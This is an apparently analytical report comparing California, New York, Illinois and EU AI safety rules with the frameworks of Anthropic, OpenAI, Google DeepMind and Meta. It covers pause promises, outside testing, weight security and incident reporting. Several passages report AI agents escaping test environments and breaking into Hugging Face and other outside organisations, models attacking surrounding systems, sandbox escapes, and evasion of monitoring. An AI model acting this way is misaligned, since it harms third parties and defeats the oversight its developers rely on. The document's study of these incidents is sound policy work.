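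The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further in two ways. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" either, but a court could have ruled on whether a risk met that standard. It would also have required developers, before they began training, to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under their control, and to consider the effect on critical services that relied on it. The requirement did not cover copies controlled by others, which matters for models whose weights anyone can download.

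SB 53 left out both provisions, but OpenAI has since built part of the second. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI put the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. SB 1047's provision also covered models in commercial use, but OpenAI's system suggests that requiring a fast shutdown of research workloads was not unreasonable.

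### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the company's original public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. As worded there, the commitment does not depend on what other companies do.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the site of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

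The measures Anthropic recommends for all developers can be much stricter than those it plans for itself. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, it thinks developers probably need security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. Anthropic believes its recommended standard would keep the world safe, but says it may not meet that standard itself.

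A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

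Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay covers a situation in which a close rival has weak safeguards, or safeguards Anthropic can't assess. Stopping would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which may also be the most likely one. The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. Neither would apply to a model that could help novices make a biological weapon but fell short of that threshold, however poor its safeguards were, though Anthropic does plan to maintain its existing protections for such models.

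Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company has that freedom, and the earlier policy was unusual because Anthropic had given some of it up.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

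The argument has some force, because a pause by one company out of five doesn't remove the danger if the other four reach the same abilities a few months later. The argument is weaker for harms that a company's own model would cause. If Anthropic's model escaped the company's control, or a thief stole the weights and used them in an attack, it wouldn't help the victims that a rival's model was dangerous too. The company making the argument also has a stake in it, and decides for itself how big its lead is and how good its rivals' safeguards are.

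Some people had relied on the old promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus with the sirens. The discussion also includes an acknowledgement that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Whatever the old wording required, Anthropic removed the promise before it was tested.

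### What the other companies promise

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also had a rule for stopping. The company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The 2025 version replaced this with the High and Critical levels. At Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

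It also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

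OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's, mainly because it still applies when developers don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI must prove that a rival has been careless before it can relax its promise. Anthropic's promise applies only if it has evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. Developers know little about one another's safeguards, so this difference may matter more than the rest of the wording.

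The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the new version came out, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that the passages on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, made only a qualified promise to stop. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or adopt additional protocols to keep the model from becoming dangerous before the safeguards were in place. The next version, from February 2025, added that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

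In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reaches the framework's critical level. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" acts as a competitor clause, because if someone else's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta's does not uniquely enable it and the duty to stop does not apply.

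Anthropic's revision is a clear example of the weakening criticised in the Summer 2026 index. OpenAI's record is more mixed, since its published text still includes the instruction to halt.

### Conditional promises and shared limits

A conditional promise can be useful. Suppose two developers would both rather be careful, but each fears being careful alone. If each promises to be careful as long as the other is, and each can see what the other does, both promises take effect and neither developer is worse off. Without that visibility, the conditions are never met and neither promise takes effect, even though both companies meant what they said. So promises like Anthropic's need either a way for companies to check on each other or an authority that holds them all to one standard. Anthropic similarly writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties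 to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took a similar view and proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passed a set level, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first level, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The stated aim is to keep companies from losing ground by taking more precautions than their rivals. OpenAI said it had halted training for safety work, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

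The proposed yardstick combines perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Perplexity would give regulators a number, but it is not a very good measure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

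### GPT-6 Astra, the first model at OpenAI's Critical level

The instruction to halt at Critical was hypothetical until August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing the model two days later.

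The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

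At this level, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development as well as at release. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

OpenAI slowed down but did not stop altogether. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls: stronger isolation of the computers that run code written by models, barriers between risky work and the internet,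 and automatic monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not meet the new requirements.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI first gave the most advanced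 cyber functions to a small group of testers. The standard version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. In OpenAI's favour, the instruction to halt applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and by the time it designated Astra as Critical it had specified some and put them in place. The framework also did not require it to publish a Critical standard. On a stricter reading, OpenAI knew on 7 August that Astra might be at Critical, and the framework calls for extreme caution even with models merely forecast to reach that level. Work on Astra nevertheless continued for the 25 days before the designation, and by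 then the requirement to halt no longer had any practical effect.

The lenient reading fits the wording better, but that is a flaw in the wording. A company that controls both the date of the finding and the content of the standard can always have the standard ready before it announces the finding. OpenAI also didn't meet the expectation of an updated framework. The April 2025 text lists security controls for High but none for Critical, and OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in blog posts instead of updating the framework.

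Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient either, because the company's framework set no figure that would have counted as a failure. The model's own training led it to refuse 91.5% of the forbidden requests in that test, and the other 8.5% got through. The share that succeeds in practice should be lower, because further filters and account monitoring are also in place.

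The laws would have asked for less in some respects and more in others.

| | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | OpenAI | OpenAI, which must describe it publicly | OpenAI, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Does reaching it stop development? | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No | Only if OpenAI finds the risk unacceptable |
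| What does release require? | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | A public report with a summary of the risk assessment | A finding that the risk is acceptable, and a report to the AI Office |
| Can an authority block the release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model under the AI Act |

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. It is unclear whether this makes the instruction to halt legally binding, because OpenAI wrote the separate Frontier Governance Framework with the law in mind and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The Commission's enforcement powers had begun a month earlier, and the Code's demands would have applied if OpenAI offered Astra in Europe.

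OpenAI has kept adding to its rules since the release without revising the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now. By November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) appeared, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the reviews apply at every stage, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, it is harder for a late designation to delay safeguards.

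## Testing, security and reporting duties

A company's internal safety review depends on its tests, so it matters who runs them, how long they last, and who sees the results. The EU's Code of Practice has detailed terms on all three. Its requirements for testing, model-weight security and incidents are more demanding than those of the three state laws, but the state laws guarantee the public more information about each new model. Company frameworks are harder to compare because many of their duties start only when the company itself judges that a threshold has been reached.

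### Outside testing

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have independent external evaluators test its models, in addition to its own staff. The chapter's text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives these outsiders the same working conditions as the company's own testers:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
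- information such as the standing instructions the company gives the model, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, so that a software bug or a refusal doesn't make the model look weaker than it is

Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is probably the most valuable of these. A finished model may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen even though it could. A tester who sees only the refusal learns that the safeguard worked in that test, but not what someone who stole the weights could get out of the model.

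Without such terms, outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none, or less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The Code's example is therefore near the generous end of what companies have done. An industry submission on a draft of the Code objected that its terms for outside evaluators went far beyond existing norms, under which companies give selected assessors access on strict conditions. That complaint is decent evidence that the Code demands more than companies would do anyway. The drafters did have some existing practice to build on. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the third draft measure by measure and collects relevant passages from companies' public documents, though these passages can promise much less than the measure requires.

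The 20 days are an example, so a company can justify a shorter period by showing that it was long enough. The Code also has two exemptions from outside testing.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on every relevant test, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Suppose the earlier model scored 60, 45 and 70 on three tests. A new model scoring 58, 45 and 69 could qualify, but one scoring 45, 35 and 85 could not, because the large gain on the third test may be dangerous even though the average is lower. The company must also have no other reason to think that the new model is riskier. This exemption is of little use to a developer whose new model is its best yet. Its weakness is that the earlier model may have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and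 so never have gone through the Code's assessment.

The other exemption is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the European AI Office.

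METR reads the Code as calling for outside testing of each new frontier model, repeated at least every six months for a company's most capable models. The repeat testing follows from a rule that the company must send the AI Office an updated report on each of these models every six months, based on a full new assessment. The rule doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. A company that replaces its best model every few months will seldom reach the six-month mark, so the rule matters more for one that keeps a model on sale for a year and keeps modifying it.

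SB 53 has no comparable duty. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, and must state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that they took no part. Anthropic's framework goes further than SB 53 by promising an outside review of the company's risk report once a model passes the threshold for automated AI research. However, reviewing the report doesn't require testing the model, and the Code's duty applies whether or not a model has passed that threshold.

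Meta declined to sign the Code, but the Code is still a benchmark for it. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the European Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to test their models.

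### Security of model weights

The Code requires each signatory to set a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. At a minimum, the goal must cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code defines such a group as about ten experienced professionals who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, and who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation.

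A large state's intelligence service has far more than 1 million euros to spend. The Code covers such services only under "other expected threat actors", so a company has to defend against them if it expects them to target it. A developer of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect this.

An appendix lists the measures, which include a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and a review of who has access at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. The security duty does not apply to a model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is logical because a thief could download the better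 model instead, but it also means that the duty covers fewer models as openly available models improve.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights and to follow the practices it describes. A developer that keeps its weights encrypted on isolated machines and one that keeps them on an ordinary company server behind a password would both comply if they described their practices accurately and followed them. Readers may be unable to tell the two apart, because a developer may redact details whose publication would endanger its security, as long as it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

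Company frameworks call for stronger security as models become more capable, and some refer to RAND's five security levels. The Code's minimum requires protection against an attacker much like the one RAND's third level is meant to stop. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, uses that level for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own. RAND's fourth level is well above the Code's minimum. Anthropic recommends it to the industry for some models but hasn't promised to reach it itself.

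For a typical frontier model, the Code's minimum is stricter than anything in SB 53 and firmer than most of what companies promise. The strictest company recommendations go further than the Code's minimum but are not binding.

### Reports on each model

The Code requires a company to give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. It must supply all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law permits redactions. A company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may deliver the full report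 up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

The public may get much less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. A company could argue that publication isn't necessary because the AI Office already has the full report.

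SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took under its framework. No California agency automatically receives a more detailed version. The developer can put this information in a system card, the report that companies publish with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A company that already publishes detailed system cards therefore has little to add, but it can no longer release a model first and publish the card weeks later.

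| Information | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of a released model | Full version to the AI Office; summary to the public if needed to assess or reduce risk | Summary to the public |
| Samples from the tests | To the AI Office | No duty |
| Risk from internal use | Covered in the report to the AI Office, if the company releases the model | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
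| Incident reports | To the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services; anonymised yearly overview from 2027 |

California goes further on models that a company uses only internally, because its Office of Emergency Services receives the quarterly summaries on internal use even if the company never releases the model. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summaries. The office and the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention the summaries.

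Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise such limits because information about unreleased models is often what national security officials would most need. They also argue that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for them, it has an incentive to assess less so that it has less to report. SB 53 is open to this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A large developer's framework must say how it assesses that risk, and the developer must follow its framework, so it can't skip the subject altogether, but it decides how thorough the assessment is.

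Companies sometimes promise more openness than California requires. Anthropic's framework, for example, commits the company to publishing its assessment of the risk of sabotage by its own models, while the state's SB 53 requires only a summary.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU deadlines start when a company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. The New York and Illinois deadlines come from METR's account of the two statutes.

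| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |
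| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

New York and Illinois have the strictest deadlines in the table for most events, but the state laws require developers to report far fewer events. The 24-hour rule only speeds up reports of events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a dangerous near miss doesn't trigger it.

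The Code also requires more detailed reports than California does. California's reporting form must include the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Amending the report later is optional. Under the Code, the first report must already cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and of any safeguards that failed.

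A company may hesitate to report an incident because it fears that regulators will use the report against it. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it isn't yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

A company's internal rules can set shorter deadlines than any of these. OpenAI, for example, gave its staff 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alarm. Responding quickly limits the damage, but it doesn't inform anyone outside the company.

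### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a closed internal test environment and, without instruction from staff, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena compared these facts with the state laws and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report them.

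All three state laws recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have taken OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The damage would have had to exceed 1 billion dollars, or the casualties 50 people.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
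- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception remains, and each of its conditions is open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena point out that the information public in July didn't show whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Independent investigators later looked into the agents' behaviour. The incident happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking ability in isolation, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove, because the damage was small and far from mass casualties.

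The case for reporting is somewhat better on that last condition than they suggest, because the incident was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the statute lists as one of the routes to catastrophe. But the law requires the deception to demonstrate the greater risk, and a successful break-in doesn't by itself prove any deception. The incident must also involve a frontier model, so at least one of the models must have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, which outsiders can't check.

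Harm without injury therefore meets California's definition only if it is a catastrophe measured in property damage or involves a qualifying deception. An ordinary break-in at another company meets neither condition. California's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that includes theft of model weights if it damages property, but that definition wouldn't cover this breach and doesn't create a duty to report.

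The Code is much clearer. It lists cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI might have objected that one of the two models was unreleased, since the AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. But the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, so the objection would have been weak if OpenAI offered it in Europe. The Code also lists a serious incident as a possible reason to update the report on a model, if the incident undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

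The deadlines in the table run from the day OpenAI announced its agents' role, on the assumption that it learned of the role that day. If it knew earlier, each deadline falls earlier by the same number of days.

| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but the Commission couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August | Very probably | 26 July |
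| California | Yes | Arguably not | 5 August, if reportable |
| New York and Illinois | No | Arguably not | 24 July, if reportable and in force |

OpenAI told the public sooner than any of these deadlines would have required it to tell an authority, but the missing detail mattered more than the timing. Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still unanswered in July, including how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI noticed the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A complete final report under the Code should answer many of them. The four items California requires would answer almost none, even if the breach had counted under its law. As long as reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses a lot attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

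A narrow definition spares the state many trivial reports and spares engineers paperwork during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena accept the point about engineers and suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and a full report after it has dealt with the incident. But they reject a narrow definition for a report as short as California's, because the purpose of reporting is to find out whether an event signals a wider danger. A law should not require the company to establish this before it reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

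### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI called for stricter AI safety laws in California. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to make developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger protections throughout development to stop models from getting round a company's internal security.

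The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face breach because it would apply before release and does not require an injury. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into three outside organisations, and the proposal would fit those cases too.

However, the passage of the amendment that Engadget quotes would require monitoring but doesn't mention a report to the state or a deadline. Unless the amendment also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in and still have no duty to tell California. The quoted wording also doesn't cover models that a company has finished testing and uses for its own work, or theft of weights that injures nobody. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, goes further on reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, three of the bill's four kinds of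 critical safety incident require no harm, and the reporting deadline is 72 hours.

Poor monitoring can delay a report, because every deadline starts only when the developer notices something. Suppose an agent in a training run gets into a government benefits portal on 1 June and sees personal records, but nobody at the developer reads the logs until 1 July. The Code's five-day deadline would fall on 6 July, 35 days after the break-in. Under the New York and Illinois laws, once in force, the 72-hour deadline would fall on 4 July if the event counted as a critical safety incident, but without an injury it probably wouldn't.

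The deadlines themselves don't penalize a developer for being slow to notice an incident. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, and to make it easy for others to report them. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it identifies incidents. Neither set of incident rules requires the developer to warn the portal's operator, although data-breach laws might. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion into its systems itself, and it disclosed the intrusion publicly five days before OpenAI named its own agents as the cause.

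## How a company's own promises become legal duties

SB 53 fixes the content of only a few duties, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents. For most of the others, the developer writes the rule and the state can then enforce it. How strict the law is therefore depends on what each company writes, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for this purpose.

### SB 53 step by step

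The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. In practice this means five steps:

1. The developer writes the framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and internal governance. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them.
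2. The developer publishes the framework on its website.
3. The developer follows the framework. This duty is what gives the company's promises legal force.
4. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
5. If the developer departs from the framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is.

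The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, even if a customer or rival discovers the broken promise.

The revision step is the loosest of the five. No agency has to approve the justification, and the act doesn't define a good one. The 30 days seem to run from the change itself. On a literal reading, a developer could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could reply that the published version still applied on 2 March, and the act doesn't settle the point. A cautious developer would publish the change first, which takes little effort.

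According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

If the state holds a company to its own commitments, precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. Anthropic's first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates this, although it came before SB 53. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days later than the policy's three-month interval allowed. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk,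 concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the interval to six months.

In 2024 such lapses could at most embarrass Anthropic, but each would be a possible violation if the framework fell under SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not departures from the framework, so good intentions might reduce the penalty but wouldn't excuse the breach. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would not have had to explain such lapses. The Attorney General can prove that a company missed a three-month deadline from the test dates alone, but proving that it failed to test "as appropriate" requires expert testimony about what was appropriate, and the company will have its own experts.

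A company can also name a threshold without promising to do anything when a model reaches it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises xAI for having no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to the decision about release, and calls such thresholds "effectively non-binding". If that is right, xAI could release a model above its own threshold without violating its framework, and California would have no ground to fine it under SB 53.

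The law limits how vague a framework can be. The penalty also covers failure to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that promised only appropriate safeguards would arguably not describe how the developer approaches any of the ten subjects. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists this among the decisions California still has to make as it begins to implement the law.

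Another drawback of precise thresholds is that, when costly safeguards depend on them, the company has a reason to decide that its model falls below them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. A company that also faced a fine for missing safeguards would have one more reason to decide close cases in its own favour.

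### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan. Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be.

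OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. It designates its Frontier Governance Framework as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their safety practices as models improve or competition intensifies. That is true of the practices a company puts in its legal framework, but Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the company made it conditional about two months later. SB 53 would have allowed this change even if the promise had been in the legal framework, because the law only requires a company to make such changes openly and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy.

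Anthropic's legally enforceable framework covers some dangers for which its voluntary policy has no thresholds, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now also lists harmful manipulation under the legal framework, which the December announcement did not mention. The voluntary policy covers automated AI research and includes a promise of an outside review once AI can automate research. Anthropic's descriptions of the legal framework don't list automated research as a separate danger.

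OpenAI's two documents are easier to compare clause by clause. Only the Frontier Governance Framework is clearly enforceable in California.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Stricter document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident | Frontier Governance Framework |
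| Highest level of cyber ability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Preparedness Framework |
| Models still inside the company | At the Critical level, safeguards must also minimise risk during development | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight | Preparedness Framework |
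| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category with no tiers yet | Frontier Governance Framework, slightly |

The legal document is stricter about the size of harm because OpenAI took the figures from SB 53. But the document mentions only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries.

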